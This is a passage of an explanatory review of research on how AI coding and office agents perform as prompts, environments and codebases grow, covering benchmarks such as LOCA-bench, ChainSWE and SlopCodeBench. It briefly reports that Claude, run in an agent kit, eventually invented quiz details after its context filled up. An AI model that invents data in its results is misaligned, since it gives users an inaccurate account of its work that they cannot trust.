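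The added code also differs from what a programmer would send, because random files from a large project mostly have nothing to do with the bug. If Chroma's finding about distractors carries over to code, these files should be less distracting than related ones. Rando and colleagues chose random files to avoid the bias of a search tool. On a smaller version of the task, they used both random files and files that a keyword search had ranked as relevant. Claude's success depended on length in both cases, although the evidence was weaker with the retrieved files (p = 0.025, against 0.005). They didn't test whether one kind of filler does more harm than the other.

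All-or-nothing scoring magnifies small losses. Suppose a fix depends on ten details, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The success rate is then *p*^10, so it falls from 28% to 3% when *p* falls from 0.88 to 0.70. A multiple-choice question needs only one correct choice, which may partly explain why those scores hardly moved. The repair score exaggerates how much skill the model has lost, but not how much less useful it has become, because a patch with one wrong line is still broken.

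The same scoring can also hide a decline. GPT-4.1 solved 1% or 2% at every length, so it had almost nothing to lose.

### Whole repositories in place of an agent's search

In the same month, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) reached a much more hopeful conclusion in *Putting It All into Context*, although the two papers share an author, Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford. Coding agents explore a repository step by step because their designers assume they can't see everything at once. Jiang and colleagues point out that every file in SWE-bench is available from the start, so a model with a large enough window could read the code instead of searching it.

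The DirectSolve method first shows the model the issue and the repository's directory tree. The model ranks the files by likely relevance using only their names. A program then strips out tests, comments, documentation and files in other languages, and adds the remaining files in ranked order until the window is full, up to two million tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro and one million for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 98.8% of issues, the prompt included the files that needed changing.

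In one reply, the model reasons about where the bug is, copies out the relevant code, reasons about the repair, and writes its edits. Each edit gives a passage to find in the file and its replacement, so the model doesn't have to give line numbers. Jiang and colleagues sampled eight replies per issue, used tests to filter the candidates, and submitted the most common remaining patch. In a variant called SelectSolve, Gemini reads the code only to name six files, and a second model writes the patch from those.

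They compared both methods with two systems of the time on SWE-bench Verified. Agentless locates the bug, repairs it and checks the repair in a fixed sequence, while CodeAct, an agent from the open-source OpenHands project, chooses its own next step for up to 60 steps. The table gives the percentage of the 500 issues that each system solved.

| System | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
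|---|---|---|---|
| DirectSolve | 38.0 | 50.8 | – |
| SelectSolve | 39.2 | – | 48.6 (Gemini 1.5 Pro picks the files) |
| Agentless | 32.0 | 47.8 | 45.2 |
| CodeAct | 18.8 | 46.4 | 58.0 |

With either Gemini model, DirectSolve's long prompt beat both Agentless and CodeAct. But the best result in the table came from an agent, CodeAct with Claude, whose window was too small for DirectSolve. The comparison somewhat favours DirectSolve because it chose among eight attempts, while CodeAct submitted one. Agentless and CodeAct were also at a disadvantage because they weren't built for Gemini. Agentless, designed around GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved only 11% of issues with Gemini 1.5 Pro until Jiang and colleagues fixed the way it parsed the model's replies. DirectSolve cost about $2.60 per issue, compared with $0.87 for CodeAct and $0.25 for Agentless.

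Jiang and colleagues then isolated the effect of prompt length better than LongSWE-Bench did. They put the files that needed changing at the front of the prompt and added others in order of relevance, so only the amount of extra code varied. Between 100,000 tokens and a million, the success rate of a single attempt fell from 39% to 31%, and the chance that at least one of eight attempts would succeed fell from 53% to 47%. These drops are meaningful but far smaller than the one in LongSWE-Bench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 22% at 128,000 tokens to 7% at a million. The position of the needed files mattered nearly as much as length. With million-token prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 32% of the problems when those files came first, 28% when they were scattered at random and 26% when they came last.

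The wording of the prompt mattered more than either. On a sample of 100 issues, DirectSolve solved 32% before selecting among patches, but only 9% without the instructions to reason step by step. A tester who left those instructions out might have concluded that the model couldn't handle long code.

### Single-prompt repair in 2026

No one appears to have published a repair test of this kind, with prompts of 100,000 tokens or more, for the leading models of late 2026. Huang and colleagues' *ATLAS* comparison used LongCodeBench, but its code score combines results for questions and repairs. Researchers have mostly moved on to agents, which choose what to read, and the single-prompt studies of 2026 use small models, short prompts or both.

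Hrubec and Cito rebuilt DirectSolve from its published description, but capped the code at 100,000 tokens and generated a single patch instead of voting among eight, with up to five more tries if the patch was invalid. GPT-5-mini solved 50% of SWE-bench Verified with prompts averaging 90,535 tokens, about the same share as Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved with far longer prompts. They also considered a cap of 20,000 tokens, but the prompts then included fewer than 70% of the needed files, compared with about 91% at the higher cap. When the model can't look for a missing file, a longer prompt adds irrelevant code but is also more likely to include the right file.

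They also shortened the code by removing comments, spacing and import lines and by abbreviating names. This cut the prompts by 42% but lowered the success rate to 38%, so losing the information hurt more than the shorter length helped. Jiang and colleagues found that removing comments and documentation raised the success rate by 5 points, but their prompts were well over a million tokens long. In Hrubec and Cito's test with GPT-4.1, at under 100,000 tokens, removing either one left the score the same or slightly lower. Differences of a few points on 100 issues are weak evidence, but they are consistent with length doing little harm below 100,000 tokens and more as prompts approach a million.

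Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) report the opposite in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*. For each of 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, they gave models 64,000 tokens of code that included every file needed for the fix. Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 7% and GPT-5-nano none. As an agent in a simple harness, GPT-5-nano solved 31% of a sample of 100 issues, in transcripts that mostly stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. Raju and colleagues conclude that agents succeed by splitting the work into short steps, with little long-context reasoning.

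Both of their models are small, which explains some of the gap with Hrubec and Cito, but the patch format probably explains more. Many of the failed patches had wrong line numbers or named files that didn't exist, and wrong line numbers can make a patch fail even if the programming idea is right. In development tests for Sam-Bodden's *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026), the model's patches in this format failed to apply in seven of nine attempts. The clearest evidence comes from GPT-4.1, which solved 1% of LongSWE-Bench at both 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. In Hrubec and Cito's test, it solved 46% of 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, with prompts averaging 87,000 tokens and edits written as passages to find and replace. The issues and the filler also differed, but they are unlikely to explain a more than fortyfold difference without the format. GPT-5-nano's 31%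 also reflects more than the shorter transcript, because an agent that makes a malformed edit sees the error message and tries again.

Even with short prompts, models fail to fix many bugs when they get only one reply. Sam-Bodden gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the right files for 70 issues that each required changes to several files. The model solved 27% of the issues with whole files in the prompt (about 25,000 tokens) and 36% with only the code around the edits (about 7,000 tokens). The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the shorter prompts also showed the model where to edit. Repeating the run with the shorter prompts changed the outcome for 6 of the 70 issues, so differences of a few points in any of these tests may be noise.

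Larger changes were harder still. *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of mobile app issues, gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, exactly the files that the real fix had changed. None solved any of the 125 tasks that touched 11 or more files. A bigger window can't help there, because the needed code was already in the prompt.

Questions about code remain easier than repairs. Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, reran LongCodeQA with newer models, then removed the answer options. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 80.5% to 42.5% at 32,000 tokens, which means that much of its original score came from recognising the right option. Its score without options was no lower at 128,000 tokens (46.7%). Maharaj and colleagues also wrote 114 questions about four large Java projects and asked the same ones at six lengths,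 so the questions did not change with length. Without options, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 71.9% at 32,000 tokens and 69.3% at a million, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 64.0% to 53.5%. Llama 3.3, with options, fell from 89.5% to 65.8% by 128,000 tokens. These projects are famous, and a model may know some of the answers from training.

*LongCodeEdit*, a test of editing, also found large differences between 2025 models. The blog post that introduced it, *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*, estimates the context length up to which each model's performance stayed high and stable. The limit was 128,000 tokens, the longest length tested, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. It was between 64,000 and 128,000 for Claude Sonnet 4, between 16,000 and 32,000 for Grok 4, and less than 32,000 for Kimi K2. A single figure for usable context, such as the 100,000 tokens that many developers quote, would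 be wrong for most of these models.

*The Recall Trap* (Adkins and Trapaidze, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model in any of these studies, on all 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. The model got 12 snippets of code per issue, in one call without tools. It solved 39.2% of issues when each snippet came from a different file, and 46.8% when the search could take several snippets from the same file. In the second case, the file that needed changing was in the prompt less often (80.6% of cases against 87.8%), so seeing more of the right file helped more than a better chance of seeing some of it. The result reversed with a plain keyword search, and disappeared when the models worked as agents that could open files themselves.

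## Agents whose task stays fixed while their surroundings grow

An agent's input grows as it collects tool results, so researchers can't test how it handles long input by padding the prompt. They have to control how much there is for it to read. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) does this with 15 office and data tasks adapted from Toolathlon, an earlier collection of agent tasks. The instruction stays the same while the mailboxes, spreadsheets and databases the agent has to search get bigger.

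*Beyond Memory* (2026) sorts the 15 jobs into three groups of five: those that combine several sources, such as checking invoices; those that analyse data, such as finding abnormal readings from factory machines; and those that change something, such as updating the stock of an online shop. The agent uses tools for email, Google Sheets, the teaching platform Canvas, the shop software WooCommerce and several databases. Zeng and colleagues built local imitations of these services so they could fill them with any amount of invented data.

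### Environment description length

In one task, the agent must list all of a student's final exams in an Excel file, sorted by start time. Some exam dates appear in Canvas announcements and the others in emails. A program creates the student's courses, exams and messages from templates. Its settings control the number of courses and the share of exams that appear only in email. It can also add courses without an exam, courses from which the student is exempt, and messages unrelated to exams.

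To measure the size of the environment, a script calls the tools that return everything an agent would need to read for the job, which here means all the course information and announcements and the full text of the relevant emails. It joins the outputs and counts their tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer. Zeng and colleagues call this count the environment description length. They used seven lengths, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with five random versions of each job at each length, for 75 runs per length and 525 in all. After each run, another script compares the final files and databases with the correct ones. There is no partial credit, so one missing exam fails the run.

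An agent's transcript can be longer than the environment description because it also holds tool calls, the model's reasoning and anything the agent reads twice. Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts averaged 33,000 tokens when the environment was 8,000 tokens long and 114,000 when it was 64,000. A transcript can be shorter than the environment if the agent doesn't read everything.

### How far the scores fell

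The main experiment used ReAct, a plain agent loop. The harness kept the whole transcript until it outgrew the model's window, then dropped the oldest text. The table gives the success rate in percent for five of the seven models.

| Model (window) | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 96K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (200K) | 96.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 45.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
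| GPT-5.2 (400K) | 72.0 | 70.7 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (1,050K) | 64.0 | 57.3 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (130K) | 78.7 | 80.0 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 16.0 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax M2.1 (200K) | 69.3 | 62.7 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 22.7 | 20.0 | 5.3 |

The other two, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking, started near 75% and ended at 5.3% and 2.7%. With 75 runs, a score in the middle of the range has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the order of GPT-5.2 and Claude at 128,000 tokens could be chance. The declines are far too large for that. (Claude's 34.0% isn't a whole number of 75 runs, so the number of runs behind that score was probably different.)

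Part of the decline comes from overflow. Four of the seven models, including Claude, had windows smaller than the largest environment. At that size, Claude's transcripts averaged 1.84 million tokens, including text the harness had dropped. Tool results made up 1.54 million of these, six times the size of the environment, because the agent kept refetching data that was no longer in its window. Even with a 128,000-token environment, Claude's average transcript was more than twice as long as its window.

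GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash show context rot more clearly. At the largest setting, their transcripts averaged 158,000 and 142,000 tokens, far below their limits of 400,000 and about a million, yet the models lost 70% and 73% of their short-context scores. Claude's score had also fallen, from 96.0% to 65.3%, by the 64,000-token setting, where its average transcript would have fitted easily in its window.

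But a larger environment also means more work. A student with more courses has more exams to find, match and enter, and one mistake fails the run. Suppose the work grows in proportion to the environment, and an agent gets each 8,000-token portion right with a fixed probability *p*, independently of the others. Its success rate over *n* portions is then *p*^*n*. Claude's *p* would be 0.96, which predicts 85% at 32,000 tokens, 72% at 64,000, 52% at 128,000 and 27% at 256,000. The measured scores were 84.0%, 65.3%, 34.0% and 14.7%. Extra work could therefore explain most of Claude's decline up to 64,000 tokens without any context rot.

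The same formula predicts a 0.5% success rate for GPT-5.2 at 128,000 tokens, but the model achieved 38.7%. Either the work grows much more slowly than the environment, or most of GPT-5.2's failures in small environments came from tasks it couldn't do at any environment size. To tell extra work from context rot, we would need a test with a fixed number of exams and a growing amount of irrelevant mail. The program that generates the data has a setting for each, but the main results don't separate their effects.

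### What went wrong in the long runs

Zeng and colleagues read the transcripts and found four kinds of failure that were rare in small environments. They illustrate each with one run and don't say how often each occurred.

The first is weaker reasoning over several sources. In the exam job, one agent's timetable was incomplete because it used the Canvas announcements but ignored the emails, and never opened the Canvas dashboard, which it needed to match exams to courses.

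Agents also lost track of instructions. One task required the agent to write the results of a website experiment in an existing file, record.csv, without changing the column names. The agent wrote "A_conversion_pct" where the file had "A_conversion %", and failed the task. Zeng and colleagues say the agent never inspected the file, but the transcript they print includes a call to open it, so the agent may have seen the right names and failed to use them some steps later.

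The third kind is stopping too early. One agent had to list all products in a shop that met certain criteria, using a tool that returned 100 products at a time. None of the first 100 qualified, so the agent concluded that no product did and finished, although the shop had more than 200. The averages show the same tendency. When the environment grew from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 made 42 tool calls per run instead of 48, and the tool results it read came to 125,000 tokens, less than half of the environment. Models that retrieved more text tended to succeed more often, although an agent can sometimes read less without harm, for example when a database query returns a total instead of every row.

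Finally, agents misquoted data they had already retrieved. In the factory job, a query correctly returned a vibration reading of 1.61 for machine M006 at 12:30, within the normal range of 0.5 to 2.0. When the agent copied the readings into a Python script, it wrote 2.46 instead, and the script reported a fault that didn't exist.

These four overlap only partly with the four that Breunig lists: distraction (by a long transcript), poisoning (a recurring error), confusion (irrelevant facts) and clash (contradictory information or tools). Breunig keeps chatbots' memory feature off because it causes confusion by mixing notes about work with those about a family project.

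The false reading for M006 could be the start of poisoning, since every later step that relied on the script would repeat the error. The agent that stopped after 100 products resembles a case of distraction. Any current model has learned that shop software returns long lists in pages, but a screen full of unsuitable products influenced the agent more. The changed column names don't fit any of Breunig's types, because nothing in the context contradicted the instruction. None of Zeng and colleagues' examples clearly shows confusion or clash, although their environments contain plenty of irrelevant mail.

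Breunig classifies failures by what is wrong with the context, while Zeng and colleagues classify them by what the agent then does wrong. Breunig's categories are more useful for choosing a remedy, such as deleting the error or removing a tool. But they don't cover an agent that fails because something it needed never got into the context, which was the problem in two of the four runs above.

### Changing the harness at 128,000 tokens

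Zeng and colleagues then fixed the environment at 128,000 tokens and tried six changes to the harness, one at a time. The table shows the success rates in percent.

| Change | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 21.3 | 10.7 |
| Delete old tool calls and results | 40.0 | 24.0 | 12.0 |
| Delete old reasoning | 37.3 | 28.0 | 12.0 |
| Replace the history with a summary | 36.0 | 24.0 | 13.3 |
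| Show the remaining space after each tool call | 41.3 | 33.3 | 4.0 |
| Give the model files for notes | 44.0 | 30.7 | 8.0 |
| Let the model call tools from code | 49.3 | 30.7 | 24.0 |

The methods that delete or summarise text made little difference. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini, they took effect only when the transcript reached 200,000 tokens. Without them, these models' transcripts averaged 141,000 and 101,000 tokens, so many runs must have ended before the harness deleted anything. DeepSeek's threshold was 100,000 tokens, well below its average transcript length, but even then the methods gained only one or two runs out of 75.

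Calling tools from code helped every model. Ordinarily, the model asks for one tool call at a time and the harness puts the whole result in the transcript. When the model can instead write a program that calls the tools, only the program's final output enters the transcript. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the model's program finds low stock by requesting products 100 at a time until it reaches the last page and keeping only those whose stock is below their safety threshold.

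This helps in at least three ways. First, it shortens the transcript. GPT-5.2's average fell from 141,000 tokens to 102,000, and DeepSeek's from 191,000 to 103,000. Second, a loop that runs to the last page keeps the model from mistaking the first page for the whole catalogue. Third, the model no longer has to copy query results into its scripts by hand, as it did even though most jobs already came with a Python tool. One such copying error turned 1.61 into 2.46. When the program fetches the readings, it uses the numbers exactly as the database returned them.

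Only the first of these benefits concerns the size of the context. The other two would help in small environments too, but Zeng and colleagues didn't test the method there. GPT-5.2 gained 8 successful runs out of 75, which on its own could be chance, but Gemini gained 7 and DeepSeek 10. Claude Opus 4.5 also improved, from 34.0% to 40.0% with Zeng and colleagues' version of the method and to 49.3% with Anthropic's. Zeng and colleagues don't know why Anthropic's version did better, since the company hasn't published its details, but they suspect it matches the way Claude was trained.

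By contrast, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 34.0% to 26.7% when Zeng and colleagues ran it in a more elaborate harness, the Claude Agent SDK. The SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, includes automatic summaries, search and subagents, and encourages the model to use them. On the Canvas jobs, Claude started many subagents to collect quizzes and assignments but didn't give them the tools to reach Canvas, so they returned nothing useful. Claude then had to do the work itself in a context that the failed attempts had already partly filled. Its work became careless as the transcript grew, and it eventually invented some of the quiz details.

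The drop is only about 7 points, so it could be chance, but the subagents' lack of tools was clearly a delegation failure that a larger window would not have prevented. Across the four set-ups, the same model with the same window scored from 26.7% to 49.3%.

### Later models on the same jobs

Other researchers have since used LOCA-bench to test their own harnesses. In *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, Xu, Li and Zhang (2026) limited Gemini 3 Flash to 128,000 tokens of context and gave it a dashboard that listed the size and age of every block in its transcript and showed how much space was left. The agent could move a block to a file and later read it back word for word. With an environment of 128,000 tokens, it succeeded in 38 of 75 runs, compared with 17 in the plain loop.

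Without the dashboard, the agent could still move blocks out and read them back, but it succeeded in only 28 runs. It moved blocks out 255 times and read them back 57 times, while the agent with the dashboard moved them out 69 times and read them back 105 times. Xu and colleagues also asked four models to estimate the length of their own transcripts, and the models' typical errors ranged from 43% to 84%. Such errors may explain why Gemini gained 12 points in Zeng and colleagues' experiment just from seeing how much space it had left.

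Xu and colleagues also tested Claude Code with Gemini 3 Flash as the model, and it succeeded in 32 runs, nearly twice as many as the plain loop. This may differ from the poor result with Anthropic's agent kit because they used a different model and a later release, from May 2026, and connected Claude Code to the benchmark's own tools, which may have avoided the missing-tool problem. Claude Code processed 6.7 million tokens per job, against 3.5 million for the plain loop, but it cost less, $1.05 per job against $1.26, because 93% of its input came from the cache.

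Comparing scores across papers is risky. Gemini 3 Flash, run in the plain loop with 8,000 tokens of environment, scored 64.0% in Zeng and colleagues' test and 84.0% in Xu and colleagues', and neither paper explains the difference.

Newer models have done much better on the largest environments. MiniMax, the developer of M2.1, released M3 in June 2026 and tested it with the benchmark's official code and the plain loop. M3 scored 49.3% in 256,000-token environments, where M2.1 had scored 5.3%. M3's window is five times as large, so part of the gain may come from no longer overflowing it.

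Lin, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Context as an Environment*, ran four harnesses on one model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. The first periodically summarised the history. The second dropped old text but let the agent search for it. The third let the model call tools from code. The fourth was their own system, Scroll, which adds a complete, searchable log of the session to the third method. The table compares their results with the others.

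| Model and harness | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, plain loop | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Code | 42.7 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash, dashboard | 50.7 | 32.0 |
| MiniMax M3, plain loop | – | 49.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, summaries | 86.7 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, search of dropped text | 88.0 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, tools called from code | 89.3 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, Scroll | 89.3 | 86.7 |

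With 128,000 tokens of environment, the four harnesses were within two runs of each other, and even the one that relied on summaries scored far above anything Zeng and colleagues had measured in February. The model therefore probably accounts for most of the progress since then. At 256,000 tokens, calling tools from code raised the score by 20 points, or 15 runs out of 75, which is too many to be chance. Scroll's additions gained only one more run, so there is no good evidence that they matter on these tasks.

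The method also depends on how well the model programs. Lin and colleagues ran Scroll with five other models, changing nothing else. In a 256,000-token environment, GLM-5.2 scored 62.7% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 58.7%, but Kimi K2.7 scored 32.0% and the small Qwen3.6-35B 22.7%. The weaker models made more errors when running their code, or stopped early on tasks that required totals. So a harness that has the model write code can reduce the load on its context only to the extent that the model writes that code reliably. None of these papers tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra.

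### The same question with software projects

LOCA-bench involves some programming, mostly short scripts and database queries, but no agent has to change a large program. *LoCoBench-Agent* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests software tasks in a similar way. It has 8,000 tasks on 1,000 projects in ten programming languages, divided into four levels by context size, from 10,000–100,000 tokens to 500,000–1 million. The tasks include finding bugs, adding features and reorganising code across files. In most runs the agent starts with only the project's README and a list of its files, and must find and read the code itself. The agent has eight tools for searching, reading and editing, and up to 50 turns.

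The test covered six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their comprehension scores stayed between 0.71 and 0.75 at every level, and several models did slightly better on the largest projects than on the smallest. Qiu and colleagues conclude that agents handle long contexts remarkably well.

The scores don't support such a strong conclusion because they don't measure whether the code works. The comprehension score averages five formulas. One of them, called "execution success rate", multiplies the share of available tools that the agent used by the share of its calls that ran without error. An agent whose calls all run without error gets 0.5 if it uses four of the eight tools and 1 if it uses all eight, whether or not it fixes the bug. Others measure consistent naming, valid imports and readability. An agent can do well on all of these and still deliver a broken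 program, so the score could stay flat while the success rate falls steeply.

The levels are also doubtful. The largest project has 41,000 lines of code, or roughly 410,000 tokens at about ten tokens per line, which is less than the minimum for the top level. The transcripts may never have become very long, because the harness kept compacting the context. It began to shorten files the agent wasn't using when the window was 40% full, summarised older turns at 60%, and at 95% kept only the last two turns and the current state of the project. Scores were low, at 0.32 to 0.37, on one formula for how consistently an agent refers back to earlier turns, and models with 128,000-token windows did better on it than models with million-token windows.

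Even with proper tests, a growing codebase might hurt an agent's performance less than a growing mailbox. In LOCA-bench, the environment description length counts text that the agent needs for the job, so doubling it roughly doubles the necessary reading unless a program does the reading. A programmer fixing a faulty date calculation, however, may need the same three files in a project of a million tokens as in one of 50,000. Those files are harder to find in the larger project, but a good search can keep the rest of the code out of the transcript.

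## Successive changes to one codebase: long context or worsening code

Developers usually ask an agent for a series of changes to one codebase, and the agent often does worse on later requests than on the first. Context rot may be one cause, because the transcript has grown by then. Another may be that the agent is working on code it wrote earlier, which may be incomplete, tangled or wrong. Researchers can separate the two causes by starting a new session for each request, which clears the transcript but keeps the code.

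### The same bugs under three conditions

Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CHAINSWE* with real bug fixes from six SWE-bench-style benchmarks. They linked fixes from the same project that touched the same files, functions or classes, which gave 100 chains with 304 bugs from 54 Python projects. All but three chains have three bugs. They kept a chain only if Qwen3.7-Max could fix more than half of its bugs when it started each one from correct code, so that few chains would fail just because the bugs were too hard.

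Each agent worked through the chains in three modes:

- **Oracle.** Before each bug, the researchers reset the project and apply the developers' own fixes for all the earlier bugs. A new agent session then starts on that code.
- **Seq.** The agent fixes the bugs in order in one copy of the project, and its own patches stay in place, right or wrong. Each bug still starts a new session with an empty transcript.
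- **Seq+Mem.** The patches stay in place and so does the transcript, including dead ends from earlier bugs.

Sessions in Oracle and Seq both start with an empty transcript, so the gap between their results shows how much building on its own code hurts the agent. Agents in Seq and Seq+Mem both build on their own code, so the gap between those results shows the effect of keeping the transcript from earlier sessions. The table gives the percentage of the 304 bugs that each model fixed, in a harness that never shortened the transcript.

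| Model | Oracle | Seq | Seq+Mem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.1 | 49.0 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 64.8 | 45.1 | 44.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.5 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.0 | 43.0 | 37.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.8 | 41.8 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.8 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42.8 | 29.6 | 28.6 |

All seven models lost 13 to 25 points when they had to build on their own patches. Carrying the transcript forward changed the score by less than two points for six of them, well within the margin of error of about 5 or 6 points. The seventh, Claude Opus 4.5, lost another 5.5 points. It has the smallest context window of the seven, so overflow may have contributed.

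Jin and colleagues also ran two versions of the harness that keep the main transcript shorter, one with summaries and one with subagents. Averaged over all three versions and all seven models, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs in Oracle, 36.5% in Seq and 36.9% in Seq+Mem. So in this test, nearly all of the decline remained when the transcript was emptied between bugs.

That doesn't prove that a long transcript is harmless. Keeping the old transcript should help by showing the agent what it changed and why, but the added length may hurt, and the two effects could cancel out to leave a gap of zero. The transcripts also may not have become very long, since most chains have three bugs and the agent had at most 100 turns per bug. For GPT-5.5, keeping the transcript raised the average cost of a chain only from $5.60 to $6.40.

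The results by position in the chain rule out another explanation, that later bugs are harder. Averaged over the three versions of the harness, Claude Opus 4.7 in Oracle fixed 60% of first bugs, 68% of second and 72% of third. Working on its own code, it fixed 60%, 38% and 24%, and when it also had the transcript, it fixed 60.5%, 39% and 25%. The fix rates for the first bug are nearly equal across the three modes, as expected, because there is no earlier patch or transcript at that point.

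### Incomplete fixes

Jin and colleagues linked some of an agent's later failures to its own earlier patches, which is a more specific problem than code that gradually gets messier. Of the later bugs that an agent failed to fix on its own code, the same model had fixed 48% in Oracle, and they call these failures chain errors. The share is rough because it rests on 663 failures, although the success rates imply about 900, and because a model will by chance miss some bugs in one run that it fixes in another. Where they could trace a chain error to a single file, the earlier patch had changed too little about nine times as often as it had changed too much.

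One example comes from MONAI, a medical imaging library. The developers fixed an early bug by changing five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. The agent made the right edit for the next bug, but a test failed because it relied on the missing changes to the other three files.

If the bug report didn't mention those three files, a careful human might have left them out too, in which case the later test checks for something nobody asked for. Jin and colleagues accept that this happens but think it explains only a small portion of the failures. Their nine-to-one ratio suggests the portion could be larger. Oracle agents also got the developers' tests for the earlier bugs, which describe the expected behaviour better than most bug reports do. So the 22-point gap between Oracle and Seq reflects missing information as well as bad code.

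The drop is smaller when measured over whole chains. The share of chains in which an agent fixed every bug fell from 20.0% in Oracle to 17.0% in Seq. An agent that gets each fix right apparently leaves code good enough for the next one, and most of the loss occurs in chains where an earlier fix was wrong or incomplete.

### Requirements that arrive in stages

ChainSWE starts from mature projects, where human developers made the main design decisions. In Orlanski, Roy and colleagues' *SlopCodeBench* (2026), the agent starts with an empty folder and has to build on its own design. The benchmark first appeared in March 2026 and now has 36 problems, each with three to eight checkpoints (196 in total). In one problem, the agent writes a tool for searching source code. At first the tool only has to search Python files, using exact and regular-expression matching. Later checkpoints add JavaScript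 and C++, then patterns based on code structure, then automatic fixes, then Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific logic everywhere at the start has to rewrite much of it twice.

The specification describes only what the program should do from the outside, and the agent never sees the tests. At each checkpoint, the agent gets the new specification and its own code in a fresh container, without the earlier conversation. arefiva (2026), in *Reading the SlopCodeBench Paper*, objects that this reset shapes the entire result, because it wipes shell history, session data and any accumulated reasoning. A developer who keeps one session open would not lose those. But the reset makes the benchmark useful here, because no decline between checkpoints can come from a carried-over transcript.

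Orlanski and colleagues measure code quality in two ways, neither of which depends on whether the program works. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complex functions. They use cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function, so that each `if` or loop adds one. Each function *f* gets a mass that also depends on its number of lines:

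mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √lines(*f*)

Erosion is the share of a program's total function mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten small ones with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones 16 each, so erosion is 200/360, or 0.56. If the agent adds ten branches and 44 lines to the large function, erosion rises to 0.69. If it instead puts about the same logic into two new functions, each with 25 lines and a complexity of 5, erosion falls to 0.49.

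Verbosity is the fraction of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. A line that does both counts once.

### What declined in SlopCodeBench

The test ran fifteen models, where possible in their makers' own harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex. Erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of complex functions per program rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly because the model repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven command-line options.

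Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python projects. Average erosion was 0.68 for agents and 0.34 for the projects, and verbosity was 0.44 for agents and 0.19 for the projects. They also report that erosion grows five times as fast in the agents' code, but that figure compares a checkpoint, which adds a whole feature, with a commit, which may change a few lines.

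Each checkpoint has core tests for behaviour that the specification states or shows, and hidden tests for less obvious cases. The share of checkpoints that passed their core tests also fell, from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. The share that passed all of their new tests fell from about 26% to about 7%, calculated from its ratio to the core rate (2.5 times lower at the start and 5.4 times lower at the end). Neither share counts tests from earlier checkpoints, so broken old features can't explain the decline by themselves.

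However, SlopCodeBench has no equivalent of ChainSWE's Oracle mode, so no agent starts a late checkpoint from a good solution to the earlier ones. The decline may therefore reflect poor code, harder late requirements or just a bigger program. Each checkpoint starts with an empty transcript, but the transcripts probably still got longer at later checkpoints, since the agent has to reread its program each time and the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the first to the last.

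A prompting experiment by Orlanski and colleagues gives some evidence that messy code isn't the main cause of the later failures. They told three GPT models to avoid a list of verbose and over-engineered patterns. With GPT-5.5, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints that passed every test, old and new, also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. With GPT-5.4, erosion fell from 0.51 to 0.28 and the same share went from 10.7% to 9.2%. The drops in the pass rate are small enough to be chance, and the instruction may have discouraged checks for unusual input that the hidden tests cover.

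### Newer models on SlopCodeBench

The strictest score, which requires a checkpoint to pass every test up to that point, has hardly moved. On the *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra has the best score at 16.3% (32 of 196 checkpoints). GPT-5.5 reaches 14.8% (29 checkpoints), Claude Opus 5.5 14.3% and Fable 5.1 13.3%. Core scores are much higher, at 69.4% for the same Astra run, 74.0% for Opus and 72.5% for Fable.

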